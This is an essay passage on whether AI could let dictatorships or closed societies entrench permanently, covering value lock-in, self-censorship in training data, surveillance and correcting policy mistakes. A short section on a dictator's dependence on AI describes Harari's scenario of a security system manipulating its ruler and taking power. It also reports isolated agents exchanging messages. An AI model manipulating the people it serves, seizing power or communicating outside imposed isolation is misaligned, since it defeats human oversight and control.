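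They also argue that liberal democracies are designed to prevent this, using elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to stop one group from taking everything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values might agree to set up a permanent institution, with AI guaranteeing that each group got part of what it wanted. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups would want so strong a guarantee when contracts, laws and elections can already bind people for as long as they find it useful.

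No government or company is close to global dominance. Hadshar observes that no country has more than a quarter of the world's economic output, that no company has even 1%, and that even the most powerful government is far from making all the important decisions. A coup in one country would leave most of the world's armies and factories outside the new regime's control.

Rapid growth could help one country dominate the rest. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output grows by 30% a year thanks to AI, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would have 99% of the total after about 25 years. But throughout that time it would have to keep other countries from copying its technology, sharing in its growth through trade, or attacking while they could still win. Hadshar mentions such complications and still thinks the outcome is possible with a concerted effort. MacAskill considers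 it fairly likely that one country or alliance will become far stronger than all others, because AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The disagreement with Goldstein and Salib is thus partly about speed, since slower growth would give rivals, courts and voters more time to respond.

Goldstein and Salib's objection is strongest against a single permanent world order and weaker against another possibility MacAskill raises, in which separate regimes each entrench themselves at home. This arrangement could last without any country dominating the others, as long as defence stays much easier than attack. A moderately strong regime could then hold its territory against stronger enemies, and regimes would no longer end through conquest. Caplan considers a darker version, taken from Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian blocs share the world. Their elites see only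 misery abroad, and each bloc needs only to keep pace with the others, which are also stagnant.

This reply meets the objection for only part of the world. Goldstein and Salib's reassurance depends on AGI emerging in liberal democracies, and by Hadshar's count nearly six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The separation of powers in the United States does nothing to prevent entrenchment in countries that have never had one. Judging by the American figures for 2025, it may not fully prevent entrenchment in the United States either.

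But permanent regional regimes would depend on defenders never losing their advantage, and new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks that the advantage might stop shifting once every important technology has been invented, but until then each regime would face all the others' discoveries. Suppose five closed blocs each have a 0.1% chance of reopening every year. Any one of them has a 37% chance of staying closed for a thousand years, but the chance that all five do is less than 1%. The first to reopen would give the elites of the other four the unwelcome comparison that Caplan thinks undermined Soviet rule. A closed region that lasts for many generations is therefore a much more plausible danger than a closed world that lasts for ever.

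The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that even a power that dominated the Earth would not rule forever, because it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. He is right about the word "forever", but a tyranny that lasted a million years would still be a serious concern.

### Whether openness could be made to last

An AGI that can enforce a dictator's constitution could also enforce one that guarantees elections and free speech, and refuse orders from any president who tries to stay in office after losing. Two open countries could also sign a treaty that binds the machines of both armies, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify compliance. MacAskill thinks some such treaties would be desirable, though they need not last indefinitely.

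His example of durable openness is the American Constitution, which gave liberal values a form that has lasted, modified but recognisable, for over two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligence first and builds those values into the institutions that follow, the founders will have shaped the very distant future.

The example better supports a constitution that people can change than one that a machine preserves. The original document protected slavery, and only later amendments abolished it and gave women the vote. Madison owned slaves. A court that could consult his ghost whenever the meaning of "liberty" was in doubt might have faithfully preserved his idea of liberty, harming the people it left out.

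Preserving openness might therefore mean preserving only the power to change an open society's rules, since it can't mean preserving all of them. Germany's constitution does something similar by forbidding amendments that would abolish democracy. An AGI could go further and guarantee that votes take place, that losing incumbents leave office and that nobody goes to prison for criticism, while leaving everything else to the voters. Such a society would pass the removal test and the criticism test more securely than any existing democracy.

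It would still have one set of rules that its members could not change, though it would be open in nearly every other respect. A defender can say that this exception is harmless, because people lose nothing worth having when they lose the power to abolish elections. That is a good answer if the fixed rules are the right ones and are clear enough to need no interpretation.

Rules about elections are less clear than they look. Goldstein and Salib point out that anyone with enough computing power could create large numbers of AI voters and tune their preferences. If a constitution guaranteed a vote to every reasoning citizen, and the guardian decided that AI systems qualified, whoever owned the most computers could control every election. If it decided that they could never qualify, it might permanently exclude minds that deserved a vote. Human judges could reconsider either decision, or voters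 could amend the rule, but a guardian built to resist amendment would keep the mistake in place for as long as the democracy lasted.

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would postpone such decisions. Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period, perhaps of centuries, in which humanity stays safe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to the debate but worry about how anyone would enforce the delay. Even at 3% annual growth, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, and society would change faster than the debate could keep up. Preventing that change might mean banning AI development or space settlement for generations, which would take an authority with much of the power the reflection was supposed to prevent anyone from having.

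A more modest arrangement would give the guardian a limited term. It might enforce elections for twenty years and then shut down unless voters renewed it, so each generation could correct its predecessors' mistakes. But a determined majority could end democracy by waiting for the term to expire. Requiring two votes, several years apart, would protect against a brief panic but not against voters who had steadily come to prefer a closed society.

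## Whether rulers with AI still make fatal mistakes

A bad decision can ruin even a regime that has disarmed its plotters and outlasted its rivals. Many writers expect closed societies to make more bad decisions than open ones, because people who fear their rulers don't tell them the truth. Soros used this argument when he predicted that Xi would fail. The argument mainly concerns the criticism test of openness, and the effect it describes takes years or decades, since a ruler can survive many mistakes.

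### What frightened people tell a ruler

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a dictator can harm people, the more reason they have to pretend to support him, and the less he knows about how many really do. Wintrobe concluded that dictators cannot safely rely on fear alone, so they also buy loyalty by overpaying some of their supporters.

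Another economist, Timur Kuran, called this pretence "preference falsification", which means hiding one's real opinion because stating it would be dangerous or damaging. Suppose 30% of a city's people oppose the ruler, and 95% of them claim in a survey to support him. The survey will show 98.5% support. If opposition doubles to 60%, and fear grows until 97.5% of opponents lie, the result will still be 98.5%. Surveying ten times as many people would make that figure more precise, but the ruler still couldn't tell whether 30% or 60% of the city opposed him.

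Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains that authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls and petition systems to learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public. If these methods fail, a small protest can set off much larger ones, and the government may fall with little warning, as happened in East Germany and Tunisia.

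Officials also hide the truth. In *China: Autocracy 2.0*, the economist David Yang (2024) describes how frightened local officials in Mao's China exaggerated how good conditions were to show their loyalty, so the central government was slow to respond to crises. Yang attributes an estimated 30 million deaths in the 1959–1961 famine to bad information and misallocated food. The Communist Party stayed in power, so a regime can survive a mistake that kills millions of people.

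### How silence passes into a model

Having AI read everything citizens write may not free a government from the dilemma, because people can keep their complaints to themselves. Suppose a government bans coal stoves to clean the air and promises gas heating, but the gas reaches only half the villages. People in the cold villages remember that the police visited neighbours who complained about an earlier policy, so they post about other things. A ministry trains a model to estimate public satisfaction from posts. Because the model finds few complaints, it estimates that 96% of people are content, and the ruler extends the ban to five more provinces.

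In an open society, a reporter could visit a village and count the cold houses, but no newspaper in this country would dare to print the number. The ministry then trains next year's model on new posts, many of which quote the official finding that people are content, so the first error helps cause the next one even if nobody in the ministry lies.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that AI can undermine autocracies by confirming what rulers already believe. They were answering Harari's claim that AI would turn centralised information into an advantage. They accepted that biased algorithms cause problems in democracies too, but argued that people there can see the bias and do something about it. If hiring software rejects members of a racial group, for example, those affected can protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, rulers may never learn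 that the software is biased.

A ruler who consulted a general-purpose assistant might have the same difficulty. He would presumably ask in the local language, and Fortune (2026) reported that commercial models tend to give more favourable descriptions of governments that restrict the press in that language than in English.

The 2022 essay offered little direct evidence for its theory. Farrell later described its arguments as "plausibility claims" and welcomed another researcher's attempt to test a similar idea.

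### Training a censor on censored speech

 

That researcher was Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in political science at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, and treated them as a record of what people said when they felt free to speak. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, Yang then obtained the model that a real Chinese company uses to decide which posts to block, and used it to identify which of the 10 million a censor would now remove. Yang could then take out those posts to simulate a population that had learned not to write them, train AI on the rest, and compare the result with AI trained on all the posts.

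In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the more self-censorship Yang simulated, the less accurately the AI picked out sensitive posts. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The AI did worst in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and wrote things missing from the training data. Adding more censored posts to that data hardly helped, while adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped considerably. Even then, the AI was much less accurate than one trained on the complete set. Yang concludes that the free world helps autocracies to censor.

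This is better evidence than the 2022 essay had, but it has limits. Chinese users may not have been entirely frank in the early posts, since they had lived with censorship for years. The experiment also used the company's model to define sensitive posts, so it measured agreement with a censor rather than with people's private beliefs. Today's language models have also been trained on far more uncensored text than Yang's AI was.

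That last point is more useful to a censor than to a ruler who wants to know how the public feels. A censor has to recognise angry sentences, and a model can learn to do that from foreign text, but it can't learn from that text how many people in Chengdu are angry and have written nothing. Measuring anger that people don't express is the problem in the survey example, and a more capable model doesn't solve it.

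Even for censorship, foreign text is an imperfect substitute for domestic text. Nathan Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that people on Chinese platforms use puns and code words that seldom appear on foreign ones. He advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly, so that they don't teach the censors their code words. David Yang considers the problem less serious and thinks foreign platforms partly make up for the shortage of data at home. If he is right, a world government without free neighbours would lose that source of data.

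Censored models may also fail at ordinary work. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese political communication, told Rory Truex about using DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, the service deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices. Pan thinks Chinese models perform very well on most tasks, and nobody knows how often politics interferes with the others. Officials could presumably get an uncensored version if they were willing to ask for one.

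### What cameras and meters can reveal

The best reply is that a ruler need not rely on what people say. If a factory manager reports full production, the electricity meter can show that half the machines are idle. In the coal-stove example, the government could have learned of the problem without anyone criticising the policy, by measuring gas use in each village or noticing that people were buying blankets and moving in with relatives.

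In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Valentin Weber (2025) describes Chinese leaders as eager for information from cameras because, unlike officials, cameras don't seek promotion or fear punishment. Systems that share data across provinces already cover two regions with more than a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials, but Weber expects it to reach Beijing directly soon.

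Social media posts can also help predict protests, even when the organisers keep quiet. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu, writing for ProMarket, analysed 13.2 billion posts from the Chinese platform Weibo between 2009 and 2013, and tried to predict 545 large protests and strikes a day ahead by counting keywords. Given one case with a strike and one without, their method would assign the higher risk to the case with the strike about 87% of the time. For anti-Japanese protests, the figure was 96%. Many of the useful posts came from bystanders and did not mention the coming protest.

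The method was much worse at finding corrupt officials, doing only a little better than guessing. Only a third of the officials whom the state charged with corruption had ever appeared in a post about corruption. Qin, Strömberg and Wu also warn that strict censorship would make social media less useful for surveillance. Their data come from a period when Weibo was relatively free, so their success is compatible with Eddie Yang's finding that repression makes such predictions worse.

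Physical sensors avoid that problem, but officials can still fake the readings, for example by running empty machines to keep the meter turning. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and to inflate threats when their superiors want vigilance. The companies that sell the software also have a reason to exaggerate its reliability. But a ruler can make lying harder by comparing several independent measures, so on balance AI should reduce false reports about things that a machine can count.

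Surveillance does less to explain what people mean by their actions. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for dumplings, many of them carrying the national flag. According to Weber, the authorities watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones and were still shocked by what happened. They could follow the students' route but couldn't tell whether the craze might turn into something else.

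Knowing more can also make it harder for a ruler to blame subordinates. Chinese citizens have long trusted the central government more than local officials, and Beijing has let local officials take the blame for unpopular policies. Weber suggests that if people believe the central government can see everything, they will ask why it ignores their complaints.

### Mistakes that better information would leave

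If sensors worked as well as their supporters hope, AI would mostly prevent mistakes about present facts. It might have revealed that China's granaries were empty in 1959. Forecasting would still be harder, because a record of how people behave under one policy doesn't show how they would behave under another, or after a sudden shock, when even an official who has obeyed for thirty years may suddenly desert.

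China's Zero Covid policy illustrates a different kind of mistake. The health codes on people's phones gave the government unusually detailed information about the people it was confining. The policy may have saved many lives in its first two years, but by 2022 it was doing increasing harm, and Xi had tied his reputation to it. Even with better data on how many people were locked in, someone still had to be free to say that the aim no longer justified the harm.

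People eventually protested in the streets. In November 2022 crowds gathered in Shanghai to mourn ten people who had died in a fire in Ürümqi, more than 3,000 kilometres away, because they believed lockdown measures were partly to blame. A system that scored each district on its local grievances could easily have missed anger about such a distant event. The government changed its policy within weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control for too long and then abruptly loosens it. Closed societies can therefore correct mistakes, but in this case protesters had to take a risk that few people are willing to take.

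Mistaken aims are the hardest errors for AI to correct, because a system that works perfectly helps a ruler pursue them more effectively. For example, a ruler who wants to make a minority abandon its language will get better at doing so. Advisers could object, but a ruler who has made many enemies has more to fear from losing power, and so has more reason to choose advisers for loyalty. Promoting people for agreeing with the government limits the use it can make of better information. David Yang reports that loyal implementation of central policy has become a much stronger predictor of promotion in China since Xi began an anti-corruption campaign in 2012.

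### A dictator's dependence on his own AI

Harari warned in a 2018 essay that AI would favour dictators, but argued in *Nexus* (2024) that it could also endanger them. He imagines a security system waking a dictator at night to report that the defence minister is planning a coup and to ask for permission to kill the minister. The dictator cannot independently check the report. He may be dead by morning if he refuses, but if the report is false, agreeing would kill a loyal minister and teach the system that it can manipulate him.

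Harari thinks an AI could take power more easily in a dictatorship, because it would need to manipulate only one suspicious man. In a democracy it would also have to deal with courts, a legislature and the press. A dictator could set up an independent body to supervise the AI, but a body strong enough to do that might also restrain him.

The scenario assumes that the dictator relies on one system. Chinese leaders have long kept several rival security agencies so that none controls what the leadership hears, and they could do the same with AI. But rival systems might share flaws if they learned from the same data, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents managed to exchange messages in July 2026. Weber worries that police will come to rely on systems too complex for them to understand. That could cause serious mistakes even if no AI system sought power.

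### Growth, rivals and the spread of AI

A ruler's mistakes endanger his regime when people outside his circle can punish him for them. Investors and ambitious citizens, for example, can withhold the money and effort that economic growth depends on. David Yang describes how China suddenly restricted digital finance, gaming, private tutoring and ride-sharing between 2020 and 2022, and reports early signs that investors became more reluctant to commit money. In surveys from 2004 to 2014, most Chinese respondents believed that hard work was rewarded, but by 2023 far fewer did.

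Yang thinks slower growth may push the government back towards coercion, partly because the technology it acquired during the boom has made coercion easier. He doesn't expect the slowdown to open the country. A ruler can respond to an economic failure by correcting the policy or by suppressing the people it has hurt, and AI makes suppression more attractive.

Rivalry with other states similarly has two opposing effects. An army that believes false reports may lose a war, so foreign enemies give a ruler a strong reason to want the truth. But a foreign threat can also unite people behind him and help him dismiss critics as traitors. Even a serious military mistake doesn't always remove a ruler from power. Vladimir Putin expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 and was badly wrong, yet he was still in office in September 2025.

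AI is spreading to both governments and their critics. According to research that David Yang cites, autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, above all during unrest, and their institutions often deteriorate around the same time. Margaret Roberts suggested in the interview with Truex that a few people could use AI to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, which used to take an organisation.

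Two decades ago, the political risk analyst Ian Bremmer drew a J-shaped curve plotting countries' stability against their openness. On it, closed countries are fairly stable, mature democracies are more so, and countries in between are the most likely to break down. In an article republished by the Nepali Times, Bremmer argues that AI will first flatten the J into a shallow U, as both very closed and very open societies become more fragile. Later, as a few governments and companies consolidate control of the best models, closed systems may become more stable than open ones. He thinks the world can avoid this only if decentralised, open-source AI prevails.

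The curve helps picture the claim, but Bremmer gives no dates or measurements for its new shape, so it is hard to test. It also describes stability, which is different from good government. A closed society could become more stable because its police had improved, while its rulers went on making the same mistakes.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations will determine how soon it affects society. This is a reason to doubt that better models alone will bring about such a change quickly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Matching a face to a file has a checkable answer, while deciding whether a policy is wise usually doesn't. If they are right, AI will improve a dictator's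 policing sooner than his judgement. Their argument doesn't automatically favour open societies, because legislatures and courts are slow to change too.

### Whether correcting mistakes becomes more valuable

Goldstein and Salib argue that the ability to correct mistakes will matter more in a future with advanced AI. Governments will face a wider range of possible futures, so they will be less certain which policies are right. Bad policies could also last longer if, for example, dictators lived much longer.

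Invented figures show how this could work. Suppose 30% of new policies are bad, good ones remain useful for 20 years, and voters replace bad ones after four. The country then spends about 8% of its time under bad policies. If nobody can remove bad policies early and they also last 20 years, the share is 30%. If a dictator's AI halves the risk of choosing badly, his country still spends 15% of its time under bad policies, almost twice the democracy's share. If greater uncertainty raised the risk of a bad choice to 60%, the share would be 23% with early correction and 60% without it, so early correction would reduce the share by 37 percentage points instead of 22.

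The advantage depends on voters keeping the good policies. If they also threw those out after four years, the democracy would be back at 30%. An open society whose voters can't tell what has worked therefore loses much of its advantage, even if its elections remain free.

A ruler can also stay in power without correcting his errors, even if correcting them would greatly benefit the public. The people harmed by a bad policy may be unable to remove him, and a rich country can survive many bad policies. Goldstein and Salib make a good case for choosing democracy, but their argument gives less reason to expect dictatorships to fail.

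Popper's claim that there is no return to the closed society has a similar limit. He meant that a state that tries to go back could never make its people obey without question. He thought such attempts lead to the secret police, and a police state could last for a century.

AI might help a state get closer to that, if the state controlled what children learned from their schools and their AI assistants. David Yang cites a 2017 study which found that a new Chinese school curriculum made students more sceptical of markets, and that the change lasted for years, even among students at elite universities. But Yang cautions that the students may not have privately believed the views they stated.
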